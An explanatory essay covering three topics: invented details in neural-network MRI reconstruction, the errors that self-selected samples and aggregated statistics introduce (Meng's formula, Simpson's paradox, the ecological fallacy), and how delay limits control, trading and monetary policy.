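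A network can avoid this kind of error by responding strongly to tiny differences in the data, but that makes it unstable. Suppose two images differ by 10 units while their readings differ by only 0.1. A method that reproduces each image to within 1 unit must produce outputs at least 8 units apart, so it magnifies the difference in readings at least 80 times. Noise can then create or remove details. In one test, ordinary random noise caused a network to erase a feature of the image. These theorems also apply to compressed sensing, though Gottschling and colleagues say its failures are arguably less dramatic.

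Real scans show similar errors. The 2020 fastMRI challenge used 7,299 brain scans. For 894 of them, the organisers withheld the complete data and gave teams only a quarter or an eighth of the lines from which to reconstruct the images. The organisers first ranked the results by a similarity score, where 1 means identical to the full scan. Six radiologists then judged how well the leading entries showed signs of disease.

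The three best teams averaged similarity scores of 0.959 to 0.964 with a quarter of the lines and 0.942 to 0.952 with an eighth. But some high-scoring images contained blood vessels or folds of the brain that didn't exist, and in others a network had made an abnormality look normal. Such errors may barely lower a similarity score, because a false structure 10 pixels across covers only about 0.1% of a 320 by 320 image. Several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth of the lines would be acceptable.

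The teams had trained their networks on scans from Siemens machines. Many of the networks also did poorly on data from GE machines, which was stored in a slightly different form.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces a knee scan from earlier work in which the reconstruction removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint. The paper introduces an algorithm that deliberately provokes such errors, which could help developers find weaknesses before a network is used on patients.

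### Typical patients and rare ones

Suppose a fast scan gives the same data for a normal fold of the brain and for a small lesion, and one in every 1,000 patients with such data has the lesion. A network trained to minimise the average squared error will show a weighted average of the two, with the lesion at a thousandth of its real strength, too faint to see. A network trained to produce realistic images will almost always draw the normal fold. Both networks are right about 999 patients but miss the lesion the scan was meant to find. Drawing the lesion every time would cause 999 false alarms for each real case. A program could mark the area as uncertain, but then patients without a lesion would also get a less complete image. Only another measurement can improve the results both for patients with the lesion and for those without it.

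In practice the network may have even less information than this, because it learns how common each structure is from its training scans. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, warn that even a large dataset may contain no examples of a rare abnormality. They use "hallucination" only for errors that look plausible.

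Older methods tend to fail visibly. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) gives over-smoothing as an example, and Granstedt and colleagues note that a radiologist who thinks a lesion looks too smooth can turn the smoothing off. They contrast this with a CT (X-ray) image that a network had sharpened from a version with a quarter of the resolution. The sharpened image showed two extra loops of bowel, an error that became evident only when the researchers compared it with an image made from the full data. They argue that a learned method could therefore lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it makes fewer serious errors than the method it replaces.

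Hospitals use the fast scan in place of a full one, so they normally have no full scan for comparison. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the danger without one. The program uses a model of the scanner and a collection of realistic images to find how far apart two realistic images can be while still fitting the same data. In the two-pixel example with a reading of 10, the extremes are (10, 0) and (0, 10).

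The largest such distance for any possible data limits how large an invented detail can be, as long as the method's outputs are realistic and fit the data. Iagaru and colleagues also proved that some small invented details are inevitable if a method is very stable, or if it fits the data and gives only a narrow range of answers. But the estimate depends on the collection of images. If the collection contains no rare lesions, the estimate can't account for one that would have fitted the data.

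### Do these errors harm patients?

Many radiologists who use learned reconstruction find it reliable when scans are sped up moderately. They can point out that long scans also have errors, because patients move, and that doctors rarely base a diagnosis on a single image. A study cited by Muckley and colleagues found that radiologists could use knee scans made four times faster with learned reconstruction interchangeably with conventional scans.

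Lyo, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, tested Deep Resolve, an FDA-cleared commercial product from Siemens. They scanned 26 patients with and without it, which gave 113 pairs of image sets, mostly of the brain and spine. The average time per set fell from 111 seconds to 54. Four readers who didn't know which images were which slightly preferred the faster ones, with an average score of 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no preference. The readers often disagreed, so Lyo and colleagues concluded that the images were equivalent in practice.

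That is good evidence about ordinary image quality but weak evidence about rare errors. The readers compared images with each other, not with proof of disease such as a biopsy. A method that hid or invented a lesion in one patient in 100 would still have a 77% chance of making no such error in 26 patients.

Iagaru and colleagues quote a less reassuring evaluation of Deep Resolve Boost, from the same product family. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The two results are compatible because an image can look better overall and still contain a small false structure.

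The strongest recent test, *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues, 2026), measured whether doctors still found cancer after researchers discarded part of the scan data to imitate faster scans. Eight experienced radiologists read scans of 120 men, 25 of whom had clinically significant prostate cancer. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for detecting cancer and the radiologists' average rating of overall image quality out of 4.

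| Speed | Detection from these images alone | Detection with other full-length images | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.86 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
| 3 times faster | 0.82 | 0.86 | 2.84 |
| 6 times faster | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.81 |

The decline in detection was not statistically significant, but with only 25 cancers, the results are compatible with anything from a small gain at the highest speed to a loss of 0.12. The radiologists rated the faster images slightly better, so their impression of quality was a poor guide to how well they could find cancer.

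The speed-ups were also less extreme than they sound. A normal scan measured the same lines three times and averaged the results. The threefold version kept only one of the three measurements, which increased noise but left out no additional lines. The sixfold version also dropped half of the lines in the normal scan. The study was therefore a milder test of invented detail than the hardest part of the fastMRI challenge.

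Learned methods can also improve detection. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, three readers looked for tumours that had spread to the brain. They reported 244 false tumours in total when the images came from a network that also increased the resolution, compared with 332 when they came from an ordinary learned reconstruction. The share of real tumours they found didn't change significantly. Both sets of images came from networks, so the study doesn't show how either compares with a conventional scan.

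When a suspicious spot appears, radiologists can often check it against a different observation. In two patients from the Deep Resolve Boost evaluation, new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, showed no lesions there. A lesion that the network erased is harder to catch because nothing in the image prompts anyone to look again.

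## What is lost when the world is sampled or averaged?

Pollsters question a few people to learn about millions, and census offices publish totals in place of individual records. Both leave out most of the information about a population. If a pollster picks people at random and they all answer, the error is small and easy to estimate, but it can be much larger when people decide for themselves whether to answer. Totals can mislead even when every record is accurate, because a pattern in the totals can be the opposite of the pattern among individuals.

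### Why 1,000 people can be enough

Suppose half of a country supports a proposal and a pollster questions 1,000 people at random. The share of supporters in the sample varies from one sample to the next, with a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth, which gives the familiar margin of error of about 3 points. As with averaging noisy readings, halving the error takes four times as many people.

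The size of a country hardly affects how many people a random sample needs. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares such a sample to a spoonful of soup. If the cook has stirred the soup well, a spoonful is enough to judge the flavour of a pot of any size. Picking people at random does the job of stirring. But pollsters can't make the people they pick answer, and many large datasets never involved random selection.

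### When people select themselves

Meng derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average, random or not. In a population of N people, of whom n are in the sample,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If supporters of a proposal are more likely to respond, ρ is positive and the sample overstates support. ρ averages zero across random samples.

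The second factor depends on the fraction of the population sampled and falls to zero when the sample includes everyone. The third, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. If everyone would give the same answer, σ is zero and one respondent is enough.

To prove the formula, let Y be a person's answer, let R be 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let f = n/N. The sample average is the population average of R × Y divided by f, so the error equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f. That covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives the formula. The proof assumes only that the recorded answers are true.

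For example, suppose five of ten villagers own boats, and three of the four who answer a survey are boat owners. The survey estimate is 75%, but the true rate is 50%. Here ρ is 0.41, the second factor is √(6/4) = 1.22 and σ is 0.5. Their product is 0.25, which is the survey's error.

In a large population, a tiny ρ can do great damage. Meng used a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate ρ for people who reported that they would vote for Donald Trump, and got about −0.005. Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. If 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had answered with that defect, the error would have been

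0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. The usual formula would have given a margin of error of less than 0.07 points. A random sample of about 400 people would have been just as accurate.

In a random sample, ρ is typically about 1/√N, which cancels the effect of the population's size. When people select themselves, ρ depends on their habits and needn't shrink as the population grows. The error is then about ρ√N times the standard deviation that the usual formula gives. If ρ is 0.005, the error is half a standard deviation in a town of 10,000 people and 76 standard deviations in a country of 230 million. Meng found this pattern in the election data, where Trump's actual share tended to lie further outside the usual 95% interval in states with more voters.

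Meng began this work after a government agency asked which to trust more, a 5% survey or administrative records covering 80% of the population. The formula shows that the answer depends on ρ. The records are only as accurate as a random sample of 1,600 people if ρ is 0.05, but as accurate as one of 160,000 if ρ is 0.005.

### A quarter of a million answers worth fewer than ten

People can seldom calculate ρ because they don't know the true average. The US vaccination campaign of 2021 was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

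| Survey | How it recruited people | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | A standing panel recruited by post from a list of addresses | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

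The Facebook survey's margin of error was only about a quarter of a point, even though its estimate was wrong. Bradley and colleagues calculated that its April estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By Meng's formula, a ρ of about 0.01 is enough to produce a 17-point error in a survey of that size. The Axios-Ipsos survey's much wider margins contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

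Pollsters often try to correct a sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated.

That explains only part of the error. The Census survey weighted by education and race, and it was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also took one round of Axios-Ipsos answers and weighted them only by age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The result was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Facebook over the same period. So careful recruitment mattered more than weighting. Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Only 21 such people took part in that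 round, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point.

The bias grew from a few percentage points in January, so both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A constant bias would have cancelled out when researchers compared one month with another. The bias could have grown even if people's habits of answering surveys hadn't changed. Early in the campaign, vaccination depended largely on eligibility. Later it depended more on personal choice, which may have been more closely related to willingness to answer a survey.

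The comparison has weaknesses. The CDC's count was subject to reporting delays, although Bradley and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they allowed for errors of 5% or 10% in it. Their ρ also includes the effect of any false answers, so it doesn't measure self-selection alone. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked missed the CDC's figure.

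*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of these findings, points out that even a somewhat biased sample would have almost no error if it included 99% of the population. The Facebook survey sampled only about 0.1% of US adults each week.

### Can a language model stand in for the missing people?

A cheaper approach is to have a language model answer for the people who didn't. Researchers describe a person, such as a 60-year-old farmer in Ohio who left school at 16, and ask the model how that person would respond. They can repeat this for millions of invented people whose ages, jobs and education match the census.

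The model's answers can draw only on its training data and the researchers' description. If training ended before the vaccines arrived, the model has no record of who took them. It may have learned which kinds of people usually accept vaccines, and that could improve on weighting by age and gender. But if people who write a lot online differ from their neighbours of the same age and education, the model may reproduce the bias that the researchers wanted to remove. Simulating more people would not remove that bias, just as collecting more Facebook responses did not.

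Researchers can measure a simulation's bias if they also question a random sample of real people. Suppose the simulation puts support for a proposal at 62%. The researchers question 1,000 people at random and have the model predict each person's answer. If its predictions are too high by 12 points on average, they subtract 12 and report 50%.

How much the model contributes depends on how well it predicts individuals. If opinion is evenly split and the model predicts 90% of people correctly, with errors equally common in both directions, the corrected estimate is as precise as one from 2,500 random respondents. If the model predicts only 75% correctly, this simple correction adds no precision, and even giving the model's answers the best possible weight raises the equivalent sample only from 1,000 to about 1,330. The method also requires the 1,000 people to be a random sample. If the farmers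 who refuse to answer surveys are missing from it too, the correction will be wrong.

### How a total can reverse a comparison

Combining data can mislead even when every record is accurate and nobody is missing. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), a British study of kidney-stone treatments, reported success in 273 of 350 patients after open surgery (78%) and 289 of 350 after a keyhole operation (83%). The keyhole operation looks better overall, but not when the patients are separated by the size of their stones.

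| | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower rate overall. This happened because 75% of open surgery patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 23% of keyhole surgery patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

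To compare the operations fairly, we can apply each one's success rates for small and large stones to the same mix of patients. Across all 700 patients, 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones, open surgery would succeed in 83% of cases and the keyhole operation in 78%, the reverse of the original percentages.

Correlations show how stone size produced the reversal. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* reports that stone size correlated 0.52 with the choice of operation and 0.20 with success. If the operations were equally good, the keyhole operation's easier cases would give it a correlation with success of about 0.52 × 0.20 = 0.10. The actual correlation was 0.06, so the keyhole operation did worse than its easier cases would predict.

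Splitting the data isn't always right, however. Splitting by stone size made sense because size affected the doctors' choice of operation, and the operation couldn't have affected the stone's original size. But suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. If researchers compare only patients who have the same blood pressure after treatment, they remove the benefit they are trying to measure. The table of results could look the same in both cases, so choosing between the total and the subgroups requires knowing what causes what.

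The kidney-stone figures also don't show which operation is better. Chance could explain a five-point difference in groups of this size, and doctors may have considered other differences between patients when choosing an operation.

### What is true of states may be false of people

In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson showed that a correlation across groups can have the opposite sign from the correlation across their members. His paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare foreign birth with illiteracy among people aged ten and over.

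| What the correlation compares | Foreign birth and illiteracy |
|---|---|
| 9 regions | −0.62 |
| 48 states | −0.53 |
| Individual people | +0.12 |

States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, yet 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States. Both can be true if immigrants settle mostly where the local population is well educated.

Suppose 10% of immigrants are illiterate wherever they live. In a northern state, immigrants are 20% of the population and 1% of the native-born are illiterate, so the overall illiteracy rate is 2.8%. In a southern state, immigrants are 1% of the population and 6% of the native-born are illiterate, so the overall rate is about 6%. The state with the larger share of immigrants has the lower illiteracy rate, even though immigrants are more likely than the native-born to be illiterate in both states.

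Drawing conclusions about individuals from correlations between groups is now called the ecological fallacy. Even when a group correlation has the same sign as the individual one, its size can be very different. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate, at a time when Black Americans had much worse access to schooling, was 0.20 across individuals, 0.77 across states and 0.95 across the nine regions. Averaging within a region removes most of the differences between individuals, and the remaining differences between regions are more strongly correlated.

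Robinson explained why no formula can recover the individual correlation from the group figures. Census totals for New England gave 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate people. These totals would be the same if none of the Black residents were illiterate or if all of them were. About 4,000 were, which Robinson knew only because the census had also published illiteracy counts by race.

### Why boundaries matter

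The choice of boundaries can change a correlation too. Imagine six districts of equal population in a ring around a lake. The table shows what percentage of each district is over 65 and what percentage votes for a certain party.

| District | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Vote for the party | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Across the six districts, the correlation between age and voting is zero. Suppose an official merges neighbouring districts into three larger areas, while every resident's home and vote stay the same. Joining 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and 5 with 6 gives areas where 30%, 40% and 50% of residents are over 65, and where the party also wins 30%, 40% and 50% of the vote. The correlation is +1. If the official instead joins 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 1, the areas with 30%, 40% and 50% over 65 give the party 50%,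 40% and 30%, and the correlation is −1.

When data are averaged over areas, the correlation between two quantities can depend on how the boundaries are drawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. In 1979 Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor studied it in Iowa, where the correlation between the share of elderly people and the Republican vote was 0.35 across the 99 counties. They used a computer to combine the counties into larger zones in thousands of different ways and found that the correlation varied widely.

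*The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter, repeated the exercise with artificial data that had the same starting correlation on the same map. In one of its more extreme cases, 1,000 random ways of drawing the zones gave these results:

| Number of zones | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 20 | −0.26 | 0.62 |
| 10 | −0.76 | 0.90 |

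Some of this spread is unsurprising, because a correlation based on only ten points is unstable anyway. But a researcher with a single official map cannot tell from its figures where they fall in the range.

Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, measured how closely population density was related to the Democratic vote in 2020. The relationship was generally positive, but its strength and its variation between states depended on whether they used towns, counties, school districts or electoral districts. In one of their simulations, two variables had a significant negative relationship at the smallest scale and a significant positive one on most of the larger maps.

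Researchers often check an analysis by repeating it with a second set of boundaries. Lee and colleagues consider this a weak check, because results that agree on two maps may differ on a third. They recommend choosing the unit that matches the process under study and defending that choice. The school district, for example, is a natural unit for studying school-board decisions. Where no unit is clearly right, they suggest comparing results across many maps.

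### What totals still allow

Totals do rule out some possibilities. Suppose a town has 100 adults, 50 of them old, and 60 of the adults voted. At most 50 of the voters were young, so at least 10 of the old adults voted, and possibly all 50 did. Turnout among the old was therefore between 20% and 100%.

In general, if a share s of the population is old and overall turnout is t, turnout among the old is at least (t − (1 − s))/s, or zero if that is negative, and at most t/s, or 100% if t/s is larger. Every value in this range fits the totals exactly, so a better analysis of the same totals can't narrow it.

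More detailed totals can narrow the range of possible turnout among the old. Suppose the town has two wards of equal size. In one, 80% of adults are old and 70% voted, and in the other, 20% are old and 50% voted. Across the town, half of adults are still old and 60% still voted. But in the first ward, between 50 and 70 of every 80 old people must have voted. In the second, any number of the old could have voted, from none to all. Turnout among the old across the town must therefore be between 50% and 90%.

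Without more data, only an assumption can narrow the range.

| Assumption about the town | Turnout among the old |
|---|---|
| None | 20% to 100% |
| The old vote at least as often as the young | 60% to 100% |
| The old vote more often, by 10 points at most | 60% to 65% |
| The old and the young vote equally often | 60% |

The economist Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that researchers should first report what the data imply without further assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time so that readers can see what each contributes. This approach is known as partial identification. Manski warns that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

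The method also applies to surveys. Suppose half of the people invited to a survey respond, and 60% of those say they are vaccinated. If none of the nonrespondents are vaccinated, the true share among everyone invited is 30%, and if all of them are, it is 80%. Inviting ten times as many people would leave this range almost unchanged if half of them still didn't respond. Most pollsters report a single figure with a small margin of error, which is justified only if nonrespondents resemble respondents, at least after weighting.

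Critics object that such wide ranges are of little use to decision-makers. A mayor deciding whether to run buses to polling stations for old people learns little from a range of "20% to 100%". The mayor may reasonably narrow it by assuming that the old vote at least as often as the young, if other towns' records support this. But the narrower range depends on those records, and it is wrong if the old vote less often than the young in this town.

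### What averages reveal

Averaging can also make a pattern visible. Suppose the number of boats entering a harbour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 15, and the average falls from 48 a day one year to 44 the next. The harbour office could learn almost nothing about the decline by comparing two single days. If the days vary independently, each yearly average has a typical error of only about 0.8 boats, so the fall stands out. But the office would need hourly counts to decide how many pilots to put on duty at dusk.

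Insurers rely on the same effect. If each of 100,000 houses independently has a 1% chance of a fire in a given year, nobody can predict which will burn, but the total number of fires will almost always be between 900 and 1,100. Climate scientists can likewise describe a typical January decades ahead without forecasting the weather on a particular day. A drought that dries out every house would make the insurer's total much less certain, because averaging doesn't remove shared variation.

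Some causes also act on whole groups. A state's school laws affect everyone who grows up there, and a study that recorded only individual characteristics would miss them. According to Harvard Medical School, Harvard researchers who revisited Robinson's work accepted the calculations but thought later scientists had read too much into them. Robinson had shown that group figures can't replace individual ones, but group figures can still be useful for studying groups.

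The right scale depends on the decision, and the people who publish statistics rarely know every decision that others will use them for. In a related objection to central economic planning, Friedrich Hayek argued that statistics leave out the local knowledge on which many decisions depend. Keeping the original records would let people add them up differently for each new question, but census offices still have a good reason to publish totals, since detailed records could reveal private facts about people.

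## What does delay cost?

All information is a little old by the time anyone can act on it. A census, for example, describes a country as it was on one day, but officials may use its figures for ten years. The delay hardly matters when the world changes slowly, but when it changes fast, acting on old information can do more harm than doing nothing.

### Where latency comes from

Delays add up along the path from an event to a response. Signals take time to travel. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so news from New York needs at least 18 milliseconds to reach London. Sensors take time to collect readings; a radar antenna, for example, has to complete a turn. Working out what the readings mean takes more time. Reporting can take the longest. Governments, for example, publish the first figures for a quarter's economic output weeks after the quarter ends.

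Physics sets a fixed minimum only for the travel time. Engineers can shorten the other delays, but doing so often makes something else worse. For example, a sensor that averages fewer readings reports sooner but with more noise.

### Balancing a stick

Anyone who balances a stick upright on a palm is fighting a delay. Once the stick starts to lean, the lean feeds on itself. If the hand stays still, a small lean grows by a factor of about e^(pt) in t seconds, where

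p = √(g/ℓ)

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared, and ℓ is the stick's effective length, which for a uniform stick is two thirds of its real length. Shorter sticks have a larger p, so they fall faster.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, give 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing the stick move and moving the hand. They proved that with a delay of τ seconds, worst-case errors in what the person sees cause stick movements at least e^(pτ) times as large as the errors themselves.

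| Effective length | Delay of 0.2 s | Delay of 0.3 s | Delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.9 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 25 cm | 3.5 | 6.5 | 23 |

In the proof, the amplification is a function T(s), whose size at s = iω is the amplification of an error that oscillates at frequency ω. Any controller that keeps the stick up must satisfy T(p) = 1. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−pτ) to T(p), so the remaining factor must equal e^(pτ) there. By a standard theorem about such functions, the remaining factor must be at least that large at some real frequency. A delay shifts an oscillation in time without shrinking it, so the total amplification at that frequency is also at least e^(pτ).

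This bound doesn't depend on the controller, so a more intelligent brain or a better program can't beat it. A controller can reduce the wobble at some frequencies, but only by allowing more at others. Leong and Doyle call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other.

A simple test suggests that most of the 0.3 seconds comes from vision. A hand that shakes in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks fairly sharp when the head shakes at the same rate. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but when the head moves, a fast reflex steadies the eyes without waiting for vision.

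The table assumes that the stick is much lighter than the arm and that the person looks at a point at or above the effective length. Looking lower makes balancing harder, and where people look can matter more than how quickly they react. If the effective length is 1 metre and the person can see only a point half a metre up, the minimum amplification rises from 2.6 to about 15, more than double the figure for the 25-centimetre stick.

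The model is crude because it has one dimension and covers only small leans. It also gives a minimum, and real people may do much worse.

### How many bits control needs

A controller also needs information fast enough to keep its error bounded. Suppose the error doubles at every step, and a random disturbance between 0 and 1 is then added to it. The controller knows only that the error lies in a range of width w. If it receives one bit per step, it can halve the range, but the doubling cancels the gain and the disturbance adds 1, so the width grows by 1 at every step without limit. With two bits per step, it can cut the range to a quarter, so the width goes from w to w/2 + 1 and settles at 2.

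The data-rate theorem gives the general rule. If an error grows by a factor a at each step, a controller can keep it within bounds if and only if it receives more than log₂ a bits per step. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter published a general version in 2004, as did Girish Nair and Robin Evans. *Control Capacity* (2017) pictures the error as a stack of binary digits. When the error doubles, every digit moves up one place, and a digit that was too small to matter becomes large enough to matter. To stop the stack from growing, the controller must cancel one digit per step, which requires knowing that digit.

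If several errors grow independently, the numbers of bits they require per step add up. A system with one error that doubles each step and another that quadruples needs more than 1 + 2 = 3 bits per step.

By the same rule, balancing a stick with an effective length of 1 metre takes about 4.5 bits of information a second, and balancing a 25-centimetre one takes about 9. The eye delivers far more than that, but the information arrives late and contains errors, which is why people drop short sticks.

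Noise on the line makes the requirement stricter. Shannon dealt with noise by coding long messages as a whole, but a controller can't wait for a long message to end while its error doubles. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* therefore replaces ordinary capacity with anytime capacity, which requires the chance of misreading each bit to fall fast enough as more of the signal arrives.

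### Remembering what is already on its way

Suppose a ship has been 10 degrees off course for some time, and its compass display shows the heading from two readings earlier. At each reading, the helmsman turns the ship to correct the full error on the display.

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the display | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 |
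| True error | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 |

The first turn fixes the problem, but the display doesn't show this yet, so the helmsman makes the same correction twice more. The ship then swings back and forth, further each time. A helmsman who remembered the turns made since the displayed reading would subtract them from the displayed error and stop after the first turn.

Delay enlarges a planning problem because an agent that observes the state d steps late must remember the last state it saw and the d actions it has taken since. With S states and A actions, the number of situations it has to plan for rises from S to S × Aᵈ. For 100 states and four actions, a delay of five steps gives about 100,000 situations, and a delay of ten gives about 105 million.

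Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, proved that a planner can convert a decision problem with delays into one without delays that differs only in having more states. The result covers late observations, actions that take effect late and costs that arrive late, whether the delays are constant or random. But the conversion doesn't make the problem easy, and according to Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021), delays often stop programs that learn by trial and error from learning anything substantial.

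### When prediction makes up for delay

The helmsman could compensate fully for the delay because nothing else was turning the ship. In general, an agent can work out the present state from an old observation if it knows how the world changes and what it has done since, except for the effects of anything unpredictable that has happened in the meantime.

How much this matters depends on what the world does with disturbances. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a and adds a random disturbance with standard deviation σ. The best prediction from an observation d steps old then has an error variance of

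σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(d−1)))

The table gives the typical error, in units of σ.

| Delay in steps | Deviations halve (a = 0.5) | Deviations persist (a = 1) | Deviations double (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 3.2 | 591 |

An observation ten steps old is almost as useful as one three steps old if deviations die away, but it is nearly useless if they double at each step. A better model can't reduce the errors caused by delay, because the calculation already assumes a perfect model.

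Other people's decisions, such as another captain's decision to turn, are often the hardest disturbances to predict.

### Races measured in microseconds

A delay too short to matter on its own can still lose a trading firm money if a rival reacts faster. Trading firms post offers to buy or sell a share at a stated price. When news changes the share's value, the firm that made the offer tries to cancel it while others try to trade at the old price. They can all see the news, so whoever acts fastest succeeds. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

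Ordinary market records can't show these races because they omit the losers' failed orders. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for nine weeks in 2015, including failed orders. The data contained 2.2 billion messages, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

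For each of the 100 largest companies, the researchers found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, about the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, but random variation in the exchange's computers put it ahead. Six firms won 82% of the races.

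An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. Firms that post offers charge everyone slightly more to cover the risk of losing such races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from London, they estimated that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. A lobbyist for high-speed traders had called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall.

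Faster equipment can't solve this problem. If every firm halved its delay, the same firms would win, and every firm would have paid for the upgrade. The races exist because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. The researchers favour frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval and then processes them together. A lead of a few microseconds would then seldom matter.

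### Decisions on figures that later change

Economic data are provisional as well as late. Statistical agencies publish early estimates from incomplete returns and revise them as more data arrive. Kozicki (2004) points out in *How Do Data Revisions Affect the Evaluation and Conduct of Monetary Policy?* that changes in method can also lead to revisions, and that even the latest figures remain uncertain.

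The economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should set:

R = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

Here π is inflation and y is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its sustainable level. The formula became famous partly because it closely matched the Federal Reserve's decisions from 1987 to 1992. But Taylor had used revised data that nobody had when the Fed made those decisions.

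Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, recalculated the formula from the estimates Federal Reserve staff had at the time. The average output gap over those years was −1.25% in the original estimates and −0.23% in figures from 1994. With inflation at 3%, that difference alone raises the formula's interest rate from 4.9% to 5.4%. In individual quarters, the original and revised data gave rates that differed by up to almost 2 percentage points. With the original data, the formula also matched the Federal Reserve's decisions less closely, and it was less accurate than predicting each quarter that the rate would stay the same.

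Waiting a few months would not have removed the uncertainty. Revisions to estimates of the output gap made between three and four quarters after the event still had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The official announcement that a recession had ended in March 1991 came in December 1992.

Revised data can also make past decisions look wrong, or right for the wrong reason. In 1992 the actual interest rate was below the rate the formula gave with revised data, and some observers praised the Federal Reserve for responding to special financial difficulties. But the original data showed a weaker economy, and with those data the formula gave a rate below the actual one.

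Many economists blamed the high inflation of the 1970s on the Federal Reserve's weak response to expected inflation. Orphanides disputed this in *Monetary Policy Rules, Macroeconomic Stability and Inflation* (2001). Using the information available when policy was set, he found that the bank had responded strongly to its inflation forecasts both before and after Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979. If he is right, errors in the forecasts and estimates were more to blame than a weak response.

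### When thinking longer makes things worse

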